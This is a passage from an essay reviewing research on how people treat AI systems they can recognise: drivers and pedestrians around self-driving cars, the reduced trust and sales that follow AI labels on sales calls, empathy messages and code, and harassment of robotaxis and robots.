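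Soni and colleagues mention two other simulator experiments, with different results. Fuest and colleagues (2020) made automated cars recognizable on a motorway and found no difference in how people drove. Trende and colleagues (2019) put 17 German drivers under time pressure at a junction and found that the drivers were more likely to accept a gap in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one. Time pressure may help explain the difference, because drivers who are in no hurry have little to gain by taking advantage of another car.

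In the largest of these experiments, *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers…*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) had 95 people pull out from side roads into traffic that included automated cars. Some of these cars drove aggressively and others defensively, and in some drives a label identified them as automated.

When participants could recognize the automated cars, they left larger gaps when pulling out in front of them if all of these cars were aggressive than if some or all were defensive. They did not make this distinction when pulling out in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic. When participants could not recognize the automated cars, they accepted smaller gaps in traffic with aggressive automated cars than in traffic with defensive ones.

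Recognizing a kind of car seems to have helped drivers apply what they had learned about it to the next one they met. In this experiment, a label probably protected the cars that did not give way easily, whereas Volvo assumed that a label would always work against its cars.

### Pedestrians

A pedestrian can hold up a car more easily than another driver can by stepping out in front of it, but she risks serious injury if it doesn't stop. In *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (2017), Rodríguez Palmeiro tested whether signs on a car affected pedestrians' judgement on a closed road in the Netherlands. A passenger controlled the car with a joystick while the person in the driver's seat pretended to drive or, in one version, read a newspaper. In other versions the car had signs on its roof, or on its bonnet and sides.

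Most participants believed that the car drove itself at least some of the time, and most said its appearance had influenced them. But neither the smallest gap in which they would cross nor the stress they reported differed significantly between the versions. People may overestimate how much a label affects them, which is a reason for caution about the focus groups in Tennant and colleagues' 2016 study, where participants predicted how they would treat cars they had never encountered.

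Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, recruited 61 people aged 18 to 27 through campus social media in China. Participants watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would cross, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The car had a visible driver, an empty driver's seat, an empty seat with a written label, or a label and a large roof sensor. A fifth version added a display that showed whether the car was going to stop.

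Participants looked at the label and the sensor more often and for longer, but neither had a significant effect on when they decided to cross. They relied mainly on whether the car was slowing down. The display helped them decide sooner. Unlike a label or a marker lamp, it gave them information they needed for the decision.

These results fit the wider research. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on how self-driving vehicles could signal to people around them, and describes a vehicle's movement as pedestrians' main source of information. It also cites an earlier review which found that external displays tend to do well in virtual reality but have more mixed results in tests with physical prototypes.

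Pedestrians could still learn to exploit self-driving cars. These experiments gave them little chance to learn this, because the cars in the videos stopped or drove on regardless of what the viewer did. On a real street, someone who steps out in front of several robotaxis and sees each one stop may be bolder with the next.

### Robotaxis in ordinary traffic

Novelty should matter less in cities where people see robotaxis every day. The robotaxi company Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its cars carry conspicuous sensors, so drivers can recognize them without a marker lamp.

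*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines moments in Waymo's published recordings when a human driver changed lanes just ahead of another vehicle. It covers 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymos and 9.57 metres for the human-driven vehicles. The difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds (7.51 and 9.25 metres).

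Of the drivers who cut in front of the Waymos, 9.1% left less than 5 metres, compared with 14.4% for human-driven vehicles. The difference in the medians comes from the Waymos having more gaps between 5 and 10 metres. That difference looks like the exploitation that Volvo predicted, in real traffic and with a large sample, but drivers who wanted to bully a robotaxi would presumably cut in as close as they dared.

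Alhuraish and colleagues see further evidence of exploitation in the fact that drivers who cut in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo. That seems to be a misreading, because the gap grows when the car in front is faster, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Some of the measurements are also puzzling. For the Waymos, the median of the smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry, although the paper defines both as distances between bumpers.

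Even if the 2-metre difference is accurate, it doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the driving. Waymos leave more space behind the car ahead, and Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that this extra space may itself make shorter gaps possible. A driver who sees a large space in the next lane may take it without checking whether the car behind it is a Waymo. Isolating the label's effect would require recordings of cars that drive like Waymos but look ordinary.

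The paper is recent, but its traffic data is older. Waymo's researchers first described the dataset in 2021, when the public could use its robotaxis only in Phoenix. Most drivers in the original recordings would have had much less experience with robotaxis than people in San Francisco or Los Angeles have today.

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence on driving style because it compares two fleets that people could recognize equally well. The study analysed recordings of Waymo's cars and of 20 test cars from the ride-hailing company Lyft at junctions where every driver has to stop and nobody has priority. Both fleets had large sensors on their roofs, but the Lyft cars drove more timidly. After a human driver had crossed ahead of it, a Lyft car took 7.4 seconds on average to reach the same spot. A Waymo took 5.3, and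 human drivers took between 4 and 5.

For each moment of the approach, Rahmani and colleagues calculated which car was on course to arrive first. Sometimes a human driver on course to arrive second went first anyway, for example by speeding up or refusing to slow down. This seemed to happen more often with the Lyft cars than with the Waymos. The researchers conclude that human drivers were more likely to force a Lyft car to yield.

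Drivers treated the two fleets differently, which suggests that the label was not decisive. Timid driving is the most plausible explanation, although the comparison is imperfect. The Lyft cars drove only in Palo Alto while the Waymos drove in six cities, and the researchers judged how often drivers took advantage of the cars partly by looking at graphs.

A driver can exploit even an unmarked self-driving car if it drives cautiously. Suppose that two cars reach a junction at about the same time, and one slows down early, stops completely and hesitates. The other driver can see within a second or two that he could go first, without knowing why the first car is hesitating. He would also go ahead of a nervous learner, so this is not hostile treatment as defined earlier, but the passengers still have to wait.

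After a few such meetings he may start to recognize the model of car. He can then tell from its shape or sensors that it is self-driving, even if the operator has never labeled it. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment learned to spot easy partners in a similar way.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles with police records for human drivers. According to a summary by Safe Home Alabama (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. So being recognizable has not made these cars crash more than human drivers do. The comparison does not establish whether unmarked Waymos would have crashed even less, and it excludes the time passengers lose when other drivers cut in.

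### Volvo's prediction

None of these studies measured the deliberate braking that Coelingh feared. The nearest measure is the Maryland count of close cut-ins, which the signs did not significantly increase. More drivers moved away from the marked car than from the ordinary one, the opposite of bullying. A small minority of people do obstruct and attack robotaxis, but a study of a few thousand passing drivers could easily miss them.

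A weaker version of the prediction has more support. Some drivers probably leave a little less room in front of a car if they think a computer is driving it, especially if they trust the technology or are in a hurry. The Delft test is the best evidence for this, though its participants only made gestures. The TRL study, which had more than three times as many participants, found no such effect at its junction.

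The label effect appears to be much smaller on the road than in the American Trust game, where people repaid an AI's cooperation less than half as often as a human's. One likely reason is that a driver who exploits a car puts himself in danger. Another is that he has to judge speed and distance within seconds, and these are more informative than a sign. The games also measured a single clear betrayal, while most traffic studies measured small changes in a safety margin.

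Leaving the cars unmarked would therefore have gained Volvo little, at least at first. If the cars had braked for everyone, other drivers could have learned to take advantage of them anyway, and more easily once they knew which model to look for. Making the cars somewhat more assertive could have protected passengers better, and Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that people might then give a recognizable car more room. But assertive driving has its own risks, and most of the British respondents in Tennant and colleagues' later survey wanted the opposite.

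The prediction could still be right in dense city traffic, where the self-driving cars have nobody in the driver's seat and other drivers have known robotaxis for years. An operator whose self-driving cars look ordinary could test this by switching marker lamps on and off at random, with the regulator's permission, and using the cars' sensors to count how often other drivers cut in. The cars would drive the same way in both cases, so any difference would be due to the lamp.

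## Discrimination against work labelled as AI

A driver can judge from a few seconds of a self-driving car's movements whether it will give way. Judging the quality of a sales pitch, a message of sympathy or a piece of code usually takes longer, so the recipient has more reason to rely on a label that gives its source. The measured effect of an AI label on such work ranges from a fall of nearly 80% in sales to no effect, and in a few cases people respond better to the AI.

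### Prejudice and reasonable inference

Discrimination against work labelled as AI means treating identical words, code or offers worse when they carry that label. Comparing accurately labelled work by AIs and humans is not enough to show it, because the work itself may differ. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes research by Karinshak and colleagues on messages that promote vaccination. People rated AI-written messages above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when neither were labelled, but preferred the CDC's when the sources were shown. The labels evidently affected their judgments, but the CDC's name may have helped its messages as much as the AI label hurt the others.

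An experiment in which people treat identical work worse when it is labelled as AI does not by itself show that they are being unreasonable. For example, a volunteer who maintains free software might find that 10% of the changes people send her are faulty, compared with 40% of those from bots. If a person and a bot then send her identical changes, it is reasonable for her to examine the bot's more closely, because she does not yet know that they are identical and the bot's is more likely to be faulty. She would be prejudiced if she still thought the bot's code was worse after reading every line of both changes and running them.

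An AI label can tell people about accountability or effort, which they may not be able to judge from even a close inspection of the work, however good it is. A software maintainer may want to know whether the author of a change will answer questions about it, or repair it if it breaks something next month. A letter of condolence matters partly because somebody took the trouble to write it. An operator who hides that an agent is an AI withholds information people need if they would have drawn a reasonable inference from it, but little they could have used well if they would have reacted out of prejudice.

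People can also reason sensibly from a label that misleads them. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants assumed the label meant that an AI had done the whole job without a journalist, not that the headline was false. Their assumption would be a fair reason for doubt if it were true, so a more precise label might do less damage. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which varied how much detail readers got about the use of AI in news writing, found that only some disclosures reduced their trust.

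### Sales calls and shopping assistants

In 2019 Xueming Luo of Temple University and three colleagues published *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment on more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Each customer got a tightly structured sales call about renewing a loan, either from a person or from a voice chatbot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, the company told some customers at the start that the caller was a bot, some after the conversation, some only after they had bought something, and some not at all.

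When customers did not know they were talking to a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by nearly 80%. By these ratios, the disclosed bot would have made about 20 sales for every 25 that inexperienced workers made from the same number of calls.

Customers who knew about the bot also ended the conversation much sooner. They were curt, and they thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The Fox School of Business (2020), where Luo teaches, adds that they had no qualms about being rude to it. The fall in purchases remained after the researchers accounted for people hanging up, so hang-ups were not its only cause.

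Luo and colleagues attribute customers' reaction to the bot to a negative subjective perception of machines, because the bot was objectively competent. This explains the customers' ratings convincingly, since the same bot sold as well as good salespeople when customers did not know it was a bot. But competence here means selling loans, and the experiment did not measure whether customers were better off with a loan. A bot's calls cost the company almost nothing, so it can afford to call everybody. A customer who hears that a bot is calling may conclude, perhaps correctly, that nobody has considered whether the offer suits her.

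Disclosure did less harm to sales when it came later. Customers who learned the truth after buying had already made their decision, so the informative cases are those who learned it after the conversation but before deciding. They had heard the whole offer, but many of them would have refused to listen if they had known the caller was a bot. In the EU, the company could not legally have waited that long, because the notice has to come by the first interaction. Customers with previous experience of AI also reacted less strongly to the disclosure, which suggests that the effect might shrink as such calls become common.

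The 2019 bot followed a script, but *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a shopping assistant built on a language model. Tannenbaum's own company built the assistant, Javo, which told visitors "I'm an AI shopping assistant". From May to September 2026, 20 websites with human sales staff in their live chat randomly assigned visitors to the staff, to Javo or to other conditions. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo while staff were on duty, 11.26% went on to buy, book or leave their details as a serious prospect, compared with 11.20% for the human staff.

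A disclosed AI thus roughly matched human sellers, but the trial does not show that the label was harmless. Javo always disclosed that it was an AI, so it might have sold even more if it had concealed this. The percentages also leave out the people the label would have put off most, those who saw that the assistant was an AI and never typed anything.

The setting also differed from the loan calls. Shoppers on a website have come to look at the goods and choose whether to start a chat, whereas the loan customers were interrupted by a phone call. The assistant's words clearly made a difference too. Tannenbaum, who has a commercial interest in the figure, reports that Javo had an advantage of 21.6% over another language model with the same chat window and disclosure. The label can't easily explain that difference, because both assistants carried it.

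AI callers sometimes get worse results than human callers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied phone calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans, and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting them to pay. Handing the borrowers over to humans after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

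This comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI label, because an AI caller may also conduct the conversation differently from a human one. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI is worse at getting promises that feel binding. If so, borrowers may feel little guilt about letting a machine down, as Americans did in the cooperation games. A lender who concealed the AI might get firmer promises, but only by making borrowers falsely believe that they owed something to a person.

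### Emotional support and medical advice

Many people dislike sales calls no matter who makes them, but labelling a message as AI can also make it less effective when it offers something people want, such as sympathy. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin and colleagues separated the effect of who actually wrote a supportive message from the effect of who recipients thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, and the AI was also better at detecting their emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI.

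The two effects were of similar size. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes the experiment as showing that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when both were accurately labelled. An operator who concealed the AI would therefore have offered support that felt better than a human's, while disclosing it would have made the support feel about the same.

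It is hard to call the recipients prejudiced, because feeling heard includes believing that somebody has listened, and a person who learns that nobody did has good reason to feel less heard. Other benefits do not depend on this belief. The same article cites research in which people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes and benefited in several ways, whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. This may be because putting troubles into words helps in itself.

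*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment that repeated the test with only AI-written replies. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic when they were randomly labelled as human-written. They gave replies with that label lower ratings the more they suspected that the writer had used AI for editing. Undisclosed AI use could therefore harm people who write their own messages, because readers who suspect AI everywhere will discount those messages too.

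In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people each rated medical advice labelled as written by a human, an AI, or a human with an AI. Those shown the AI label found the advice less empathetic and less reliable than those shown the human label did. Both differences were small, at just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The label had no effect on how comprehensible people found the advice.

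This pattern looks more like inference than general hostility. Readers can judge for themselves whether advice is comprehensible, but they can't easily check whether it is reliable, so they may rely on the label for that. If they were mainly worried that no human would take responsibility for the advice, they should have rated advice from a human with an AI higher than advice from an AI alone, but participants rated the two about the same. Either they assumed that the AI had done most of the work, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did with headlines, or any mention of AI was enough to lower their opinion.

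### People who admit to using AI

Professionals who use AI tools face a similar choice about disclosure. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people who disclose using AI are trusted less. Their 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned he had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

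People who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when they said that it had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. It made no difference whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary. But trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI, for instance after running the work through a detector.

Hiding AI use therefore risks losing more trust than disclosing it would. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, hiding preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is below one half. If exposure reduces trust five times as much, the chance must be below one fifth. Someone who uses AI to write a single cover letter may go undetected, but a company whose chatbot talks to thousands of customers will find hiding it much harder, because any customer could publish the conversation.

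These experiments concern people who use AI, and some of the results do not carry over to an AI that hides what it is. Schilke and Reimann argue in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that trust falls because readers first see the use of AI as a departure from the usual way of working, then doubt the person's commitment to the job and whether the work expresses his own judgement. A professor who hands his grading to ChatGPT may be avoiding work his students expected him to do, but nobody suspects a chatbot of avoiding work just because it is an AI.

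*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 article argues people trust a human who discloses AI help less than an AI that does the same task alone. When a person and a tool share the work, it is unclear who is responsible for what. An AI agent that identifies itself at least avoids that confusion, so the losses of 16 to 20% are a poor guide to what its operator would lose by disclosing that it is an AI.

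### Code from bots and AI tools

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project by submitting a "pull request", which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. The treatment of bots' pull requests on GitHub, a large website for shared code, looks like severe discrimination. In data from January 2019 to May 2020, projects merged 73% of the 13.8 million pull requests from people but only 37% of the 6.9 million from bots. The first human response also took much longer if the author was a bot.

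But the two groups of requests differed. Most of the bots' requests updated outside software that a project relied on, which is rarely urgent. Dependabot, the busiest of these bots, closes its own requests when they become obsolete, which means many of the unmerged requests were never refused by anyone.

Neglect may explain more of the poor treatment of bots' work than hostility does. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020) followed a bot for 41 days as it tidied up a student team's code. The students knew it was a bot. They accepted ten of its 14 pull requests and rejected none, but the other four were still open at the end because few students felt responsible for reviewing them. Unlike the human members of the team, the bot could not walk over to a colleague and ask for a review.

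Maintainers also have practical complaints about bots. In *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues interviewed 21 people who maintain or contribute to open-source projects or build bots for them, and found that noise was a central problem. A bot can post more comments and requests than volunteers have time to read, so a maintainer may ignore it to protect her time without believing that its code is bad.

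Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the AI label. Murgia and colleagues, in *Among the Machines* (2016), built a bot that answered questions about error messages on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The bot first posed as a human and later, with its functions unchanged, revealed that it was a machine. Users reacted quite differently to the two versions. However, because one run followed the other, the questions or users may have differed between them.

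In a better-controlled study, *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 60 real pull requests to 37 computer science students in a brain scanner and varied whether the author appeared to be a man, a woman or a machine. The students were less likely to accept changes labelled as written by a machine. They admitted to a bias against machines but not to a gender bias, although they were also more likely to accept changes they thought women had written.

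The students saw each pull request for only 25 seconds and could not run the code. Relying on the label was partly reasonable in those conditions, especially in 2020, when programs that repaired code had a modest record. Programmers also do not distrust machines with every task. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) also found that people reviewed patches differently depending on the supposed source, but its participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

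Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2019) concealed a bot because they expected this bias. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* describes the bot, which looked for failed tests in open-source projects and tried to fix the bugs before the developers did. The researchers submitted its patches under the name of Luc Esape, supposedly a software engineer in their laboratory, who had a profile picture and looked like an eager junior developer. They thus falsely claimed that the author was human, which goes well beyond not mentioning that it was a bot. They considered the disguise necessary for a fair test of whether a machine could compete with human programmers, and they revealed it afterwards.

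In the first half of 2018, the researchers proposed 12 patches from the bot Repairnator under the name Luc Esape. A member of the team had checked each patch, and developers merged five. A developer merged the first 35 minutes after that check and wrote "Thanks for the patch!" But the researchers did not submit comparable patches under Repairnator's own name, so it is unclear whether using the name Luc Esape made any difference.

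Some owners of the other projects never answered. Others asked for further changes, which Repairnator could not make. It would have helped these owners to know that they were dealing with a program. Because of the disguise, they thought they were writing to a junior developer, who could normally act on a reviewer's comments, and they spent time on feedback that the program could not use.

Programmers now use AI tools daily, and the evidence from 2026 is milder. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that humans had written before ChatGPT, parts of which were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex, but their eye movements suggested that they did not read them more thoroughly.

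Extra review time burdens the reviewer, but it is not necessarily discrimination, because a careful reviewer may still accept the code. The labels in this experiment also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it, for example to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which they could not do for unlabelled code.

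Butler and colleagues found no penalty for using AI. At Microsoft, 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with random labels for whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 points on a standardized scale, too little to distinguish from zero. The junior label lowered them by 0.18 points, and engineers also rated the same code as less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

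Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. That probably matters, because in an earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, and this penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Familiarity with AI may not fully explain the difference, since people who like AI are also more likely to adopt it, and Schilke and Reimann observed a loss of trust even among frequent users.

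The Microsoft result has two other limits. The AI label was part of a short message above the code, and the researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed it. Of the written feedback they examined, 12% on labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% on unlabelled code, so some participants had noticed. More importantly, the label described a human author who had used AI as a tool, so somebody at the company would still answer for the code. Reviewers might treat an agent that submits code on its own more like the machine in the 2020 experiment, and they would have more reason to if nobody was accountable for its code.

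### Where an AI label helps

An AI label can also attract people. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 396 participants in which consumers were more willing to buy from a company that used an AI, rather than a human, to make sure it kept to moral standards. The average intention to buy was 5.14 with an AI and 4.64 with a human for products where moral risks were less salient, and 4.86 and 4.48 for products where they were more salient. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes to AI. One plausible reason is that people expect a machine to apply the rules without favouritism or concern for a bonus.

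The supposed coldness of machines can be an advantage when people are afraid of being judged. A patient may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a receptionist how much he drinks, if he knows it is a chatbot. If a clinic named the chatbot "Emma" and let patients think it was a member of staff, they would feel embarrassed again and might answer less honestly.

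## Harassment of machines that people can recognise

Throwing eggs at a driverless taxi counts as harassment because the thrower gains nothing except perhaps some satisfaction, whereas a customer who hangs up on a bot avoids a sales call. Evidence of such harassment comes mostly from news reports and prosecutors' statements, along with a few studies of robots in public places.

### Cones and eggs in Denver

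Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, and a man soon started targeting its cars. He would stop his own car in front of a Waymo and place orange traffic cones around it. Waymo programs its cars to treat cones as marking a no-go area, so the car stayed put while he threw eggs at it. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) takes these details from a police report quoted in the Denver Post.

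By late November the man had apparently done this at least 30 times. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, attributes the count to the police. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which relays a newspaper report, attributes it to Waymo and says the company's investigator had reported only seven of the attacks to the police.

Waymo said it had to take the egged cars out of service for a time and spend about $2,000 on cleaning. That is about $67 per attack if the sum covers all 30 attacks, or about $286 if it covers only the seven in the police report. Neither figure includes the fares Waymo lost while the cars were off the road.

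The district attorney's office had not charged anyone by 3 December, when Stumpf wrote about the case. "Because there was no damage, we don’t believe that a crime was committed", its spokesman told the Denver Post. Prosecutors considered it a civil matter, but they kept collecting evidence of possible damage and said they would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to stop the man. Nobody had publicly identified him by then, although police had photographs and video of him and had traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers.

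The prosecutors' reason depends on damage to property, and egg can be washed off without lasting damage. Much of the harm in Denver was lost time, which a test of physical damage leaves out. In San Francisco, by contrast, prosecutors charged a man in August 2025 with four counts of vandalism against Waymos, three of them for damage of more than $400, according to the SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025).

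The Denver man relied on the cars' caution, as a driver does when he cuts in front of a self-driving car because he expects it to brake. But a taxi driver boxed in by the cones could have got out and moved them. Waymo can't have its cars ignore cones, because cones also keep traffic out of roadworks. Barmann (2026) recounts in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the company temporarily suspended its freeway service in May 2026 because its cars were already having trouble in roadworks.

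### Attacks in Arizona and California

People attacked Waymo's cars long before the company reached Denver. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at its test vans and slashed their tyres, even though many of the vans still had a safety driver at the wheel. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo. Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear whether a celebration had got out of hand or the crowd was hostile to robotaxis.

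The best-known attacks took place in downtown Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. People climbed onto Waymos, smashed their windscreens and set some of them on fire. The attacks harmed no passengers or Waymo staff, according to Fortune (2025), but police warned people to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

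People probably did not burn the Los Angeles cars because an AI drove them. They also vandalized Lime's electric hire scooters, which nobody mistakes for AIs. The cars were empty and would stop for anyone who stood in their way, so they may have been the easiest large objects to destroy without hurting a person. If so, the absence of a driver made the cars easier to attack but was not what people were angry about.

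In July 2026 a bystander in East Hollywood filmed a man on top of a driverless car, pulling devices off its roof. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested the man on suspicion of vandalism, but gives no motive.

### Passengers inside the car

In the most serious recent case, two men attacked a Waymo at a junction in San Francisco's Marina District late on 9 May 2026, while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), one of the men grabbed the bumper and the car stayed where it was. As the men climbed on the car and smashed its windows, Watson asked Waymo's remote support staff to move it, but they declined. He reported a possible cut from the glass, later sought therapy, and said he had feared the men would kill him.

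Watson says the attack lasted about ten minutes, during which he could not even sound the horn. Barmann adds that the police classified it only as "malicious mischief". Waymo, the car's owner, refused to give Watson its video of the attack. The police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges, so Watson depended on the company to pursue the case.

A car that won't move while somebody is holding its bumper protects that person from injury, which is usually what everyone would want. In Watson's case it protected the attackers but left the passenger in danger. A human driver might have judged the danger differently and reversed away. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* draws a similar contrast in discussing another attack, by a "very angry, anti-robot man". It argues that the social and cultural aspects of driving,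 as well as the mechanical ones, matter a great deal to how a self-driving car operates.

### How common attacks are

Nobody seems to have published a rate of attacks on robotaxis per mile or per trip, so it is impossible to say whether harassment is becoming more frequent or just more visible as the fleets grow. According to Stumpf, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by December 2026 and were adding about 4 million a week. At that pace, one attack a day would be about one per 570,000 miles.

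Mileage is easier to find than the number of attacks. Police records would give a poor count, because in Denver Waymo had reported fewer than a quarter of the attacks it knew about. News reports are worse, since they favour dramatic incidents such as a car being burned over minor ones such as a man blocking a taxi for half a minute. A local rate could also depend heavily on one person. One man seems to have carried out all 30 of the Denver eggings, and the city might look entirely tolerant if he moved away.

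A rate of attacks on robotaxis would also need a comparison with ordinary taxis, whose drivers face violence and abuse too. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of these attacks happened because the car was a machine.

### A robot in a shopping mall

Researchers have been able to observe harassment more closely with wheeled robots. One team followed Robovie II, a robot with human-like behaviour, as it moved around a shopping mall in Osaka. Children surrounded it so that it couldn't leave, called it names and covered its sensors. Some kicked it, beat it or bent its joints.

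The researchers then asked some of the children why they did it. Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* reports that 35% did it for enjoyment, 22% out of curiosity and 17% because others were doing it. Elektor gives these as shares of 28 children, but they match eight, five and four children out of 23, so the researchers probably did not count every interview. The sample is tiny either way, and young children may not know their own motives well, but people who have just been kicking a robot are rarely interviewed at all.

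In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Dražen Brščić and colleagues had a robot in a mall move somewhere safer, such as a busier area, when children seemed likely to abuse it. This reduced the number of incidents, but the children still disrupted the robot's work because it could not do its job while getting away. Stern or polite words from the robot did not seem to help much.

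*Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) reviews later research on the problem. The causes are not fully understood. Abuse tends to escalate gradually, and it is very hard to stop once several children have joined in. People consider it wrong to bully a robot, but less wrong than to bully a human, much as Americans in the Trust game felt less guilty about cheating an AI. Some studies found mainly children abusing robots, while others also observed adults doing it.

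Adults have harassed robots elsewhere. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) lists a man who beat a security robot to the ground in Silicon Valley, a group in San Francisco who covered a robot in barbecue sauce and wrapped it in a tarpaulin, and a man in Moscow who attacked one with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help. hitchBOT had hitchhiked across Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before somebody in Philadelphia decapitated it in 2015. As with the robotaxis, these striking cases don't show how many robots people left alone.

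Nishiwaki and colleagues focus mainly on how harassment harms people. The robot's work stops, its owner may lose money, a person may get hurt if someone pushes the robot over, and children who watch may learn to do the same.

### Rudeness to chatbots

People can't physically attack a chatbot, but they can insult it. In the loan-sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, customers who knew that the caller was a bot were curt with it, at least partly because it was labelled a bot. But being curt to get off the phone is very different from staying on the line to abuse the caller.

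Not every insult to a chatbot is harassment in the sense used here. A customer who swears at an automated helpdesk after it has misunderstood him three times may be angry about the service, and might have sworn at an equally unhelpful person.

### What the attackers want

Curiosity and fun are the motives with the most direct support, because the children in Osaka gave these reasons themselves. Most people who attacked robotaxis have not explained why, but an anonymous activist group called Safe Street Rebel has. In July 2023 the group disabled robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In a video, it encouraged others to do the same ahead of a vote on whether to let the companies expand. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes the activists as "anti-car", so they did not object only to the software and might have opposed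 extra taxis with human drivers too.

Many other residents were angry about how the cars drove. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes public comments about robotaxis that ran red lights and stop signs, parked in a bus stop or failed to let pedestrians cross. The broadcaster KQED reported that the cars had also driven into building sites and emergency scenes. In autumn 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. On 4 July 2026, stalled Waymos blocked key streets in San Francisco after the fireworks. Someone who resents a company's cars because they block his street is reacting to their conduct and is not necessarily prejudiced against machines, though none of this justifies smashing a windscreen with a passenger behind it.

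The evidence that fear over jobs motivates this harassment is weaker than it looks. Tangermann suggests that the Denver man may have a grudge against driverless taxis, since Lyft competes with Waymo and his Corolla comes from a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the car's registration, and nobody has publicly identified the man. If he does drive for Lyft, he might even hope to gain a few fares by keeping Waymos off the road, although 30 eggings would hardly change his earnings.

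### Which machines an operator can hide

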